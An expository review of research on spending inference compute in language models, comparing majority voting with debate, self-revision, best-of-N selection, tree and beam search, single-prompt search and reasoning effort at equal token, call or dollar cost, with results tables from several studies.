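Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared debate with voting on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the debate, three copies of the model answered each question, read each other's answers and answered again. The debate got 74.0 per cent of the questions right using 2,539 tokens per question, while a single chain of thought got 72.0 per cent right using 292. A plain vote over as many chains as would fit in 2,539 tokens got 79.2 per cent right.

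### Building the baseline

To compare any method with voting at equal cost, a researcher needs a curve of voting accuracy against cost. Mirzaei built one in four steps.

1. The model writes a pool of 16 independent chains for each question.
2. To estimate a vote over N chains, the program draws N of them at random, takes the most common answer and adds up their tokens. It does this 200 times each for N = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16.
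3. The averages give eight points of cost and accuracy, and straight lines join them.
4. The program measures how many tokens the rival method wrote per question and reads off the accuracy of voting at that cost.

Running the eight votes separately would take 52 chains per question instead of 16. In the example above, a chain averaged 297 tokens, so the debate used as many tokens as 8.5 chains, and its baseline lies on a straight line between the accuracies of the 8-chain and 12-chain votes. Voting accuracy usually rises quickly and then levels off, so this line slightly underestimates the baseline and gives the rival method a small advantage.

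*SETS* (2025) built such curves by trying many settings of a method at each cost and joining the best results. This suits tree search, which has at least two settings, k and b. However, the best of many results is partly due to luck, which gives methods with more settings an advantage. Choosing the settings on some questions and testing them on others removes this advantage.

### Seven strategies under one cap

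A simpler approach is to give every method the same maximum budget. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues compared seven strategies this way: voting, least-to-most prompting, Tree of Thoughts, debate, Reflexion (the model evaluates its answer, writes down what went wrong and tries again), Plan and Solve (the model writes a plan first) and Progressive Hints (the model is given its earlier answers as hints).

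The main tests used 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), TheoremQA (university questions that need a theorem), HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models from 2023. Wang and colleagues allowed 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output tokens. Voting could therefore use 20 chains. Debate used six copies of the model for three rounds (18 calls), and Reflexion could produce ten answers with nine reflections between them.

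Under this cap, plain voting generally beat both debate and Reflexion, except on HotpotQA, where the results were about equal. For Plan and Solve and least-to-most prompting, the researchers sampled several solutions with each prompt and took a vote, so these tests in effect compared prompts. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt was competitive in most of them, though Plan and Solve did better on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5. Progressive Hints did worst of the three.

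In debate, extra calls can add little diversity. The first round is identical to a vote over six chains, because the copies have not yet read one another's answers. From the second round on, accuracy rose more slowly than for a vote, while the token count grew quickly because every copy read the earlier answers. Wang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the answers in each round, which is zero if all the answers agree and increases as they become more evenly spread. If six copies split evenly among three answers, the entropy is 1.10 (with natural logarithms), and if five of them agree, it is 0.45. With GPT-3.5, entropy fell from round to round on all five sets of questions.

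Entropy also falls when the copies converge on the right answer, so a fall isn't necessarily harmful. But if they converge without becoming more accurate, the later rounds add tokens and hardly any new information. Mirzaei found the same tendency in smaller models, where all three copies agreed on 48 to 91 per cent of questions after two rounds. A 2025 proof by Choi and colleagues, which Mirzaei cites, may explain why. In their model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so any expected gain comes from the vote.

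### Tree of Thoughts against a hundred chains

Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used. The table gives coverage and the share of puzzles on which the method's top-ranked answer was right. For the chains, the top-ranked answer is apparently the most common one.

| Model | Method | First answer right | Any answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
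| GPT-4 | Tree search, b = 1 | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | Tree search, b = 3 | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | Tree search, b = 5 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 100 chains of thought | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | Tree search, b = 5 | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 chains of thought | 4% | 46% |

With GPT-4, the tree did better on both measures. The chains levelled off early, so giving them more compute would have helped little, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the tree's advantage remains after accounting for the compute it uses. This is the best evidence from the period that tree search can be worth the compute, though it comes from one puzzle chosen because single chains fail at it.

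They also conclude that chains are the better choice for models weaker than GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, the chains have higher coverage than the tree (46 per cent against 35), which supports this, but they score lower on the first answer (4 per cent against 25). Coverage is the fairer score here because a program can check the solutions. On a task without such a check, the tree would be the better choice on these figures.

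Widening the beam from one partial solution to three added 12 points, but widening it from three to five added nothing. The difference of three puzzles between b = 3 and b = 5 could easily be chance, but the wider search certainly cost more. Yao and colleagues had measured 45 per cent for b = 1, 20 points less than the later experiment, which used a higher temperature and probably a different version of GPT-4. Small differences between published scores for this puzzle therefore mean little.

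### The comparison with margins of error

Wang and colleagues gave no margins of error, which are wide with 100 questions per task. Mirzaei estimates them at 3 to 8 points in either direction, larger than many of the differences between methods. To get firmer results, Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

The two new methods were Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, and best-of-8, in which it writes eight solutions and then picks one. Mirzaei also ran a forced version of Reflexion that always makes three further attempts, even if the model has judged its answer correct. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of a vote at the same cost, in percentage points.

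| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, temperature zero | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan and Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
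| Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, after correcting for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. The method tested was reliably worse than voting in ten of the 36 comparisons and reliably better in none. All ten involve a model judging or rewriting its own work. Only two of the ten remain after a stricter correction across all 36, but the three methods in the bottom rows did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons. That consistency suggests a real difference, although the comparisons share questions and baselines, and Mirzaei formed this grouping after seeing some of the results.

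Reflexion's good scores on the smallest model were in effect scores for a single chain of thought, because the 1.5B model judged its first answer correct on every question and never tried again. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77 per cent of GSM8K questions but only 31 per cent of MATH questions. A program that decides when to branch can similarly fail to branch, so a test of one should report how often it branched.

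No method was reliably better, but with 150 questions the experiment could typically detect only differences of 5 or 6 points, so it may have missed small benefits. Mirzaei also limited each call to 1,024 tokens, which cut off many long solutions to MATH problems. The single-answer methods lost at least a tenth of their answers this way, while best-of-8 and debate lost less than one per cent. On the 109 problems that every method finished with the 7B model, best-of-8 was 2.7 points better than voting, although it was 2.4 points worse on all 150. On the 101 that every method finished with the 3B model, Plan and Solve's advantage grew to 8.5 points. These subsets aren't a better test, because they leave out the longest and hardest problems, but they show that the token limit affected the ranking.

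Mirzaei did not test tree search, reasoning models or any model above 7 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that small models waste tokens when they review their own mathematics, but they do not show whether branching is worthwhile for a leading model in 2026.

### Beam search on easy and hard questions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared tree search with sampling at equal cost on 500 test problems from MATH. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model now long out of date, and trained a separate evaluator to score individual steps. To create the evaluator's training data, they had the model complete partial solutions many times and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

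Best-of-N sampling generates N whole solutions and uses their scores to choose an answer. Snell and colleagues used a weighted vote, adding up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. Their beam search generates N candidates at each step, keeps the best N/M and generates M continuations of each. They call M the beam width, but M is the number of candidates per partial solution, k, and the beam width, b, is N/M. With N = 256 and M = 4, for example, the search keeps 64 partial solutions. Both methods generate roughly N solutions' worth of steps, so the researchers treated their costs as equal, without counting the evaluator's computation.

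At small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. As N grew towards 256, its advantage shrank, and it often fell behind. The researchers then divided the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them.

- In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-N did not.
- In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better.
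- In the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the evaluator. A search that generates many candidates will probably find some that score well for the wrong reasons, and it then builds on them. They found solutions padded with repetitive steps that contributed nothing, and others that stopped after one or two steps. On easy problems, the model usually finds a good solution without search, so searching can add little and may still mislead it. On harder problems, good steps are rarer and the evaluator's guidance helps more than its errors hurt.

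They also tried a lookahead search, which generates up to three more steps before scoring a candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes up to four times as much compute, and it generally did worse than the other methods given the same compute.

These results don't isolate the branching factor. In the comparison by difficulty, M stayed at 4, so a larger budget raised b but not k. In another version, M was the square root of N, so b and k rose together, reaching 16 each at N = 256. The results do show that when the evaluator makes mistakes, a wider search can lower accuracy as well as waste money.

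Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the budget, for example 16 generations instead of 64, by choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty. To avoid favoring a method that did well by chance, they chose it on half of the problems in each difficulty group and tested it on the other half. But they estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 samples, eight times their largest budget, and didn't count those samples in the comparison. A real system would have to estimate difficulty with much less compute to save any overall.

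Snell and colleagues' experiments with revision add to Mirzaei's results. They trained a model specifically to correct its earlier answers, and a series of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. Even this model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the researchers had to choose among all the versions by vote or by score. Revision can therefore be a better use of compute than independent attempts, but probably only in models trained to revise.

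*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise reports that the best way to use a fixed compute budget varies with the model, the evaluator and the difficulty of the problem. With the best strategy for each case, a model with 1 billion parameters did better on MATH-500 than one with 405 billion.

Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran Tree of Thoughts on the same 100 puzzles with GPT-4o, a newer model than Wang and colleagues had. It solved 63 per cent at 29.6 cents per puzzle. They then searched for better settings that wouldn't raise the cost per puzzle, and the score rose to 66 per cent, or three more puzzles. Finding those settings would have cost 1,224 dollars, or 154 dollars with stored results. They didn't compare the search with repeated sampling at the same price. They also repeated the comparison from *Graph of Thoughts* on sorting 128 numbers with GPT-3.5.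 Splitting the list did better again, making 12.7 mistakes for 5.0 cents, while Tree of Thoughts made 18.4 for 15.9 cents.

### Changing only the evaluator

An equal-cost test of a whole tree search cannot separate the effect of the candidates from that of the evaluator, so Wang and colleagues replaced one part at a time in the Game of 24, with b = 5 throughout.

| Proposes moves | Evaluates moves | First answer right | Any answer right |
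|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, three times | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, once | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | Random choice | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |

The tree lost its advantage when it chose among candidates at random. Less than 1 per cent of its final answers were right, compared with 7.6 per cent for ordinary chains. In the simple theory, a tree with a random evaluator does as well as a chain, but that assumes the candidates are as good as the steps in a chain. Here the model listed many possible moves, most of them probably bad, whereas in a chain it writes only its first choice. In that case, listing many candidates gives worse results than a chain unless the evaluator can pick out the good ones.

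The evaluator did not have to be very good, though. With GPT-4 proposing moves and GPT-3.5 evaluating them, the search found a solution to 72 of the 100 puzzles and cost 33.53 dollars. With GPT-4 in both roles, it found a solution to 76 and cost 159.87 dollars. The four extra solutions cost about 32 dollars each and could be due to chance. These prices imply that about four-fifths of the money in the all-GPT-4 search went on evaluation. Scoring each move once instead of three times lost only one puzzle, which fits the earlier estimate that repeated scorings by one model add little. A weaker proposer did far more damage than a weaker evaluator, as in the original experiment by Yao and colleagues. It cut the share of puzzles solved from 76 to 38 per cent, even with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

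GPT-4 was a much poorer judge on ordinary questions, where Wang and colleagues asked it whether its own answers were right. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows the score a judge would get by accepting every answer.

| Task | Right answers it accepted | Wrong answers it rejected | Correct judgements | If it accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99% | 16% | 94% | 93% |
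| MATH | 91% | 46% | 71% | 55% |
| TheoremQA | 95% | 23% | 55% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 3% | 68% | 67% |
| CommonsenseQA | 99% | 6% | 90% | 91% |

GPT-4's judgements were clearly better than accepting every answer only on MATH and TheoremQA. On HotpotQA it accepted 97 per cent of its wrong answers, so a search that relied on its judgements could hardly have told good candidates from bad. Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the model's confidence in it, which helped on GSM8K and MATH but not on the other three tasks.

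Mirzaei isolated the evaluator's effect even more clearly. In best-of-8, the model picks one of eight solutions, but a program can instead pick the most common answer among the same eight without any extra model calls. Because both methods use the same samples, any difference in results comes from how the answer is chosen.

| Model and task | Model picks | Program counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
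| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The smallest model chose the first solution about three-quarters of the time, whatever it contained. At 7B the gap nearly closed, and chance could explain what remained. This is mostly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. On GSM8K, the model's pick differed from the most common answer on 30 of 150 questions at 1.5B and on 8 at 7B. When they differed and one of them was right, it was usually the most common answer. At 7B there were only about five such questions on GSM8K and six on MATH, too few to predict what a much larger model would do. Mirzaei also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which a 7B model trained to judge solutions beat majority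 voting.

### How good an evaluator tree search needs

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about which part of a tree search matters more. Chen, White and colleagues, in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, emphasise the evaluator. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K. They compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes five complete programs and the evaluator picks one.

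The experiments varied the evaluator's quality by using an artificial one that had access to the correct results but reversed its scores a set share of the time. When this evaluator was right at most 80 per cent of the time, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90 per cent, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking. The real evaluators mostly fell short of 90 per cent. Given a right and a wrong program, GPT-3.5 chose the right one 64 to 72 per cent of the time, and 77 to 90 per cent when it was also given the results of running the programs. The table compares GPT-3.5 with those results to a perfect evaluator.

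| Task | Re-ranking, GPT-3.5 | Tree search, GPT-3.5 | Re-ranking, perfect | Tree search, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 67.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 22.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 47.6% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Only the 5-point gain on Spider with a perfect evaluator was statistically significant. Tree search was so slow that its GSM8K scores come from just 100 questions. The comparison also gave tree search more computation than re-ranking. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, tree search took 296 seconds per question and re-ranking took 17, yet tree search was no more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo reached 94 per cent on pairs of GSM8K programs, above the threshold, but the researchers considered it too expensive to use in the full search.

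In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, by contrast, Chen, Wang and colleagues tried open models of different sizes in each role on the Game of 24 and concluded that the proposer matters more.

| Proposes moves | Evaluates moves | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Gemma 2B | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 33.4% |
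| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, one chain | None | 10.4% |

With the 70B evaluator, the larger proposer raised the success rate eighteenfold. Replacing an 8B evaluator with a 70B one barely changed the success rate, but replacing the 2B evaluator with the 8B one tripled it. With the 2B evaluator, the tree was no better than a single chain. The evaluator therefore matters a great deal until it is good enough for the task, and after that the proposer limits the result.

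This largely reconciles the two studies. An 8B model is good enough at judging whether three small numbers can make 24, but GPT-3.5 was not good enough at the harder task of judging whether a half-written database query will turn out right. Chen, White and colleagues also used only one proposer, so they could not have measured the effect of a better one. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their trees with single answers, which leaves open whether repeated sampling would have matched them at the same cost.

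### Calls, tokens, dollars and delay

Whether two methods have equal cost depends on the unit of measurement. The table uses the example from the first section, which compares a search of 220 calls, each with 400 input tokens and 50 output tokens, with chains that each have 400 input tokens and 200 output tokens. The last column gives the number of chains that equal the search in each unit.

| Unit | One chain | Tree search | Chains at equal cost |
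|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 220 | 220 |
| Tokens read and written | 600 | 99,000 | 165 |
| Price | 0.14 cents | 14.3 cents | 102 |
| Tokens written | 200 | 11,000 | 55 |
| Tokens written in sequence | 200 | 300 | No limit |

The last row represents delay if there is enough hardware to run all the chains at once. A researcher who counts only output tokens would compare this search with a vote over 55 chains, while one who counts calls would compare it with a vote over four times as many.

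Wang and colleagues prefer to measure cost in total tokens. To show why, they built a deliberately unfair method that packed several solutions into each call. It beat voting on MATH when cost was measured in calls, but never when it was measured in tokens. However, this measure counts a GPT-3.5 token the same as a GPT-4 token, despite their different prices. The cheap evaluator in the Game of 24 cut the bill by 79 per cent, but would have saved almost nothing in total tokens.

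Mirzaei counted only written tokens, which favours methods that reread a lot. Counting the tokens read as well puts best-of-8 further behind voting. For example, the gap for the 3B model on MATH grows from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Self-Refine and forced Reflexion also reread earlier text and must run their steps in sequence, so they would probably lose by more under most other measures.

Which method ranks higher can also depend on whether tokens or time are counted. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with letting one chain run longer, using the reasoning model s1.1-32B on MATH-500. The longer chain reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but voting could reach it up to 1.6 times as fast. The longer chain is therefore the better choice for a user who pays by the token, while voting is better for one who is waiting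 for a reply.

The software also affects time and price. When Fricke and colleagues ran the Tree of Thoughts calls one after another, a Game of 24 puzzle took 782 seconds on average. Running independent calls at the same time reduced this to 31 seconds at the same price. Storing results and reusing them whenever the same numbers recurred, even in a different puzzle, further reduced the time to 22 seconds and the price from 29.6 to 16.1 cents. That saving depends on solving many similar puzzles, and they found that storing results saved nothing on sorting or HotpotQA.

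## One prompt against many

A tree search uses many of its tokens to resend the question, the instructions and the steps so far with every call. A model can avoid this by carrying out the whole search in one answer.

### How one answer can contain a search

In the Game of 24, a model given 8, 6, 4 and 4 might start with 4 − 4 = 0, find no way to make 24 from 8, 6 and 0, and go back. It might then try 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 4, 4 and 2. Combining the two fours doesn't help, but 4 + 2 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The model does this search without an outside program directing it. Each token it writes depends on the text before it, so its failed attempts can influence which option it tries next.

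Separate calls don't have access to each other's results, so two calls with the same prompt may make the same bad first move. But they can run at the same time, a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, and a program can check each result. In a single answer, the model has to keep track of which options it has tried, recognise a solution when it reaches one, and finish before it reaches the length limit. Long answers also take more computation per token than short ones.

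### Algorithm of Thoughts

In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could search in this way if its prompt contained examples. They gave it five solved puzzles, as in an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, but included the dead ends. The researchers produced these examples by writing down their own searches, then putting the notes into a uniform layout. They tested GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles as Yao and colleagues.

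| Method | Puzzles solved | Calls | Prompt tokens | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% | 1 | 421 | 46 |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9% | 100 | 42,100 | 4,620 |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 69% | 109 | 13,900 | 5,500 |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | 71% | 1 | 5,450 | 998 |

The 13,900 prompt tokens for tree search are close to the roughly 14,000 implied by the original price. At the same GPT-4 prices, Algorithm of Thoughts cost about 22 cents per puzzle and tree search about 75 cents. Algorithm of Thoughts made 99 per cent fewer calls but cost only 70 per cent less, because its one prompt is long.

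The two-puzzle difference in accuracy could easily be chance, and Yao and colleagues had reported 74 per cent for the tree. One call seems to have done about as well as the tree for less than a third of the price.

The single call failed on 29 puzzles. On nine, the model ran out of tokens before finding a solution. On four, it found the right steps but wrote the final expression incorrectly, and on three it reached 24 but kept searching. The other 13 involved various mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic. When the researchers wrote out the answer by hand wherever the model had found one, the score rose to 78 per cent. One advantage of running the search in an outside program is that it avoids these bookkeeping mistakes.

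On 20 small crosswords, the scheme used two calls, one to get five candidate words for each row and column and one to search for a combination that fitted. It got 52 per cent of the words right with about 4,800 tokens. Sel and colleagues list Tree of Thoughts at 46.5 per cent, with more than 200 calls and 118,500 tokens. They say they took this score from the original paper, but in that paper Yao and colleagues report 60 per cent for their main method, so the tree may have been ahead. On 100 questions from each of two other benchmarks, the two methods scored nearly the same. The single prompt got 89 per cent on GSM8K and 84 per cent on StrategyQA, and the tree got 90 and 83 per cent.

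The need for hand-written examples limits the method more than these small test sets do. Whoever writes the examples has to know how to search that type of problem. The examples also influence how the model searches, and it wrote longer searches when they contained more dead ends. Still, the model examined fewer positions than an ordinary depth-first program, apparently because it tried promising moves earlier, so it was not simply copying the procedure.

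### Training a model to search

The five examples did not help GPT-3.5, which solved 3 per cent of the puzzles with either kind of prompt. Sel and colleagues then trained it on 900 examples. Its score rose to 12 per cent when the examples were ordinary chains of thought and to 63 per cent when they were written searches.

Reasoning models have learned to search in a more general way. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and successful attempts become more likely. If checking a result or abandoning a bad approach leads to more correct answers, the model learns to do it more often. Developers don't need to write a search procedure for each type of problem, and users don't need to put one in the prompt.

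Training a model to search within one answer is not always better than repeated guessing. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues compared the two in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), using very small models with 17 and 38 million parameters. Models trained on complete records of a depth-first search, including its dead ends, searched within one answer. Models trained only on correct solutions wrote many independent answers, and a program checked whether any was right.

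With equal computation, the independent answers did better on CountDown, which is like the Game of 24 with a different target each time, while the single long answer did better on hard Sudokus. Solution length may explain part of this. A CountDown solution has three steps, but a Sudoku with 20 of its 81 cells filled needs about 60 correct entries, and an independent attempt that gets one wrong has to start again.

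The training examples also mattered. On CountDown, the searching model copied the inefficiencies of the search it had learned from and wrote out steps it could have done without writing them down. When Qin and colleagues left the last step out of the training searches, the model did about as well as independent sampling. Reinforcement learning then improved the searching model at every budget. It made the other model's single answers more accurate but repeated sampling less useful. If reinforcement learning has the same effect on larger models, it would reduce both the need for an outside vote and the benefit of one.

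### Adding tree search or votes to a reasoning model

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared an eight-way vote with a beam search of width eight. The table gives the results for three open reasoning models. The AIME columns combine 60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

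| Model | AIME, beam | AIME, vote | GPQA, beam | GPQA, vote | Tokens, beam | Tokens, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 71.7% | 72.2% | 34,800 | 32,000 |
| QwQ-32B | 41 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 68.2% | 66.7% | 107,000 | 106,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 69.2% | 69.2% | 98,900 | 89,600 |

For about the same number of tokens, voting did better than beam search on the mathematics and about equally well on the science. Widening the beam left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and QwQ-32B's accuracy fell sharply beyond a width of two. However, this beam search keeps the texts that are most probable under the model and has no evaluator, so it is closer to the token-by-token search that did badly with UL2 in 2022 than to Tree of Thoughts.

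*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) covers methods that score or revise answers, including best-of-N and repeated revision. Majority voting outperformed these methods on MATH, AIME and GPQA, with both reasoning and non-reasoning models. This makes voting the baseline other methods should be compared against, but the results don't show how well a step-by-step search with a good evaluator would work on the leading models of late 2026.

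Reasoning also changes the answers that go into a vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated this effect using Qwen3, whose reasoning users can switch on or off, so the comparison is between two modes of the same model with the same training. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks.

With reasoning on, wrong answers were more alike. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched rose from 30 to 49 per cent, and the number of different answers it gave across the test fell from 542 to 334. The chance of a match rose on all five benchmarks at both model sizes tested. This makes voting less reliable, because a popular wrong answer can win. But the share of questions on which fewer than half of the model's answers were correct also fell, from 37 to 14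 per cent on average.

These two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500. Across eight model settings, an eight-way vote removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. Because the reasoning models were already 95 to 96 per cent accurate, they gained only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the models without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, which leave more room for improvement, the vote removed 16 per cent of errors for the reasoning models and 9 per cent for the others.

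### Many samples on easy questions

Voting adds very little accuracy when a model is already nearly always right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled up to 20 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and up to 15 from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HotpotQA, 20 samples raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but used about 20 times the tokens. On MATH-500, Pro scored 98 per cent with one answer, 99.2 with three and 99.6 with 15, and token use again grew roughly in proportion to the number of answers.

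Loo concludes that routine voting is wasteful and can do harm. The evidence for waste is fairly good, though it rests on few questions. Flash-Lite answered only 250, so its gain of 0.4 points is a single question. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks were easy for these models, and the results don't apply to problems that the models often get wrong. The result for Pro looks better if we count errors, since three samples eliminated three in five and 15 samples eliminated four in five. Three samples may be worth three times the price when a mistake has serious consequences.

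The evidence that more samples reduce accuracy is much weaker. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 rose until about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo suggests that the extra samples added occasional wrong answers. But a second model read all the answers and picked the most consistent one, instead of the program counting votes, so the fall may have come from that model having more text to read, or from chance.

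A plain vote is very unlikely to cause such a fall on easy questions. If a model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time, a vote over 15 answers comes out wrong about three times in 100,000. Althoubi found that voting gave the wrong answer to at most 0.2 per cent of the questions that a model usually got right.

A model that combines the answers can also choose a correct answer that only a few samples reached. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model read 16 answers and reasoned about them before giving its own. This worked better than a majority vote, particularly when fewer than half of the 16 were right. When more than half were right, the final answer was correct over 98 per cent of the time. That rate is very good on hard questions, but on a test where a single answer is already right 98 per cent of the time, getting even 1 or 2 per cent of these cases wrong could cancel the whole gain.

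Loo also argues that a strong model's answers are nearly identical, leaving little for a vote to correct, but this is not true of all easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped in families of four variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right in a single run, but on average they answered all four prompts correctly in every run for only 85.8 per cent of the families. Some of their errors therefore appear only in some runs or variants, and a vote can remove errors of this kind.

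### More votes or more reasoning

Many current models let the user set how much they reason before answering, so money for extra votes could go to extra reasoning instead. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) compared these options at Khan Academy, an online education provider. The models read 900 conversations in which school students explained their mathematics, and judged whether each student had met each of two or three criteria. Three trained people had each made all 2,100 judgements, and their majority decision served as the correct answer.

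Frohn measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table gives kappa and the cost of 1,000 judgements, and its last column shows each model's best result at a higher reasoning setting. Seven votes cost seven times as much as one call.

| Model | One call, least reasoning | Seven votes, least reasoning | One call, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
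| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750, $0.27 | 0.761, $1.89 | 0.743, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756, $0.95 | 0.767, $6.65 | 0.763, $1.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701, $3.22 | 0.714, $22.54 | 0.763, $6.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.713, $0.67 | 0.720, $4.69 | 0.782, $2.81 |

Increasing the votes from one to seven produced no statistically significant gain. More reasoning improved accuracy overall, but mainly for the last two models in the table. GPT-5.4 already reached 0.760 at its low reasoning setting, for $3.95. The two smaller models did worse at that setting than with no reasoning. Choosing a better model helped most. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.794 at its low setting for $3.88.

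The votes added so little because each model nearly always repeated its own judgement. Repeated calls to the same model agreed with each other at 0.89 to 0.97 on a similar scale, well above the model's agreement with the human raters.

Frohn tested voting only at the lowest reasoning setting, with a prompt that limited the written explanation to 25 words. Longer and more varied reasoning might have left more for a vote to correct. The apparent gain from voting also depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 0.564 at temperature zero and almost 0.2 higher with seven sampled votes, but a single sampled call produced nearly all of that gain.

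### Harder problems

Extra attempts help more on difficult problems, especially if a program can check the answers. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind tests on 167 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62 per cent of them with one attempt, and 78 per cent with eight independent attempts and a program that chose among them by running the full set of tests. Those tests include the hidden ones that determine the official result, so 78 per cent is the coverage of eight attempts, meaning the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. A user with only a few test cases would get a lower score.

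Gu and colleagues also let the model see its earlier solutions before trying again. This did worse than the same number of independent attempts, both on these problems and in a vote on the 2025 AIME, although in principle seeing earlier solutions should help the model avoid its previous mistakes.

- Length was not the problem. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt did not lower accuracy.
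- Choosing among the successive solutions by the same method as the independent ones narrowed the gap on programming but did not close it.
- The successive solutions resembled each other more, and the model reasoned much less before writing them. In one case it gave 147 as its seventh and eighth answers to a problem, with almost the same explanation, although the correct answer was 735.

Seeing earlier attempts has a drawback, because the model tends to copy them. Specific feedback can overcome this. When a program reported the errors from the full set of tests after each attempt, successive attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash performed as well as independent ones.

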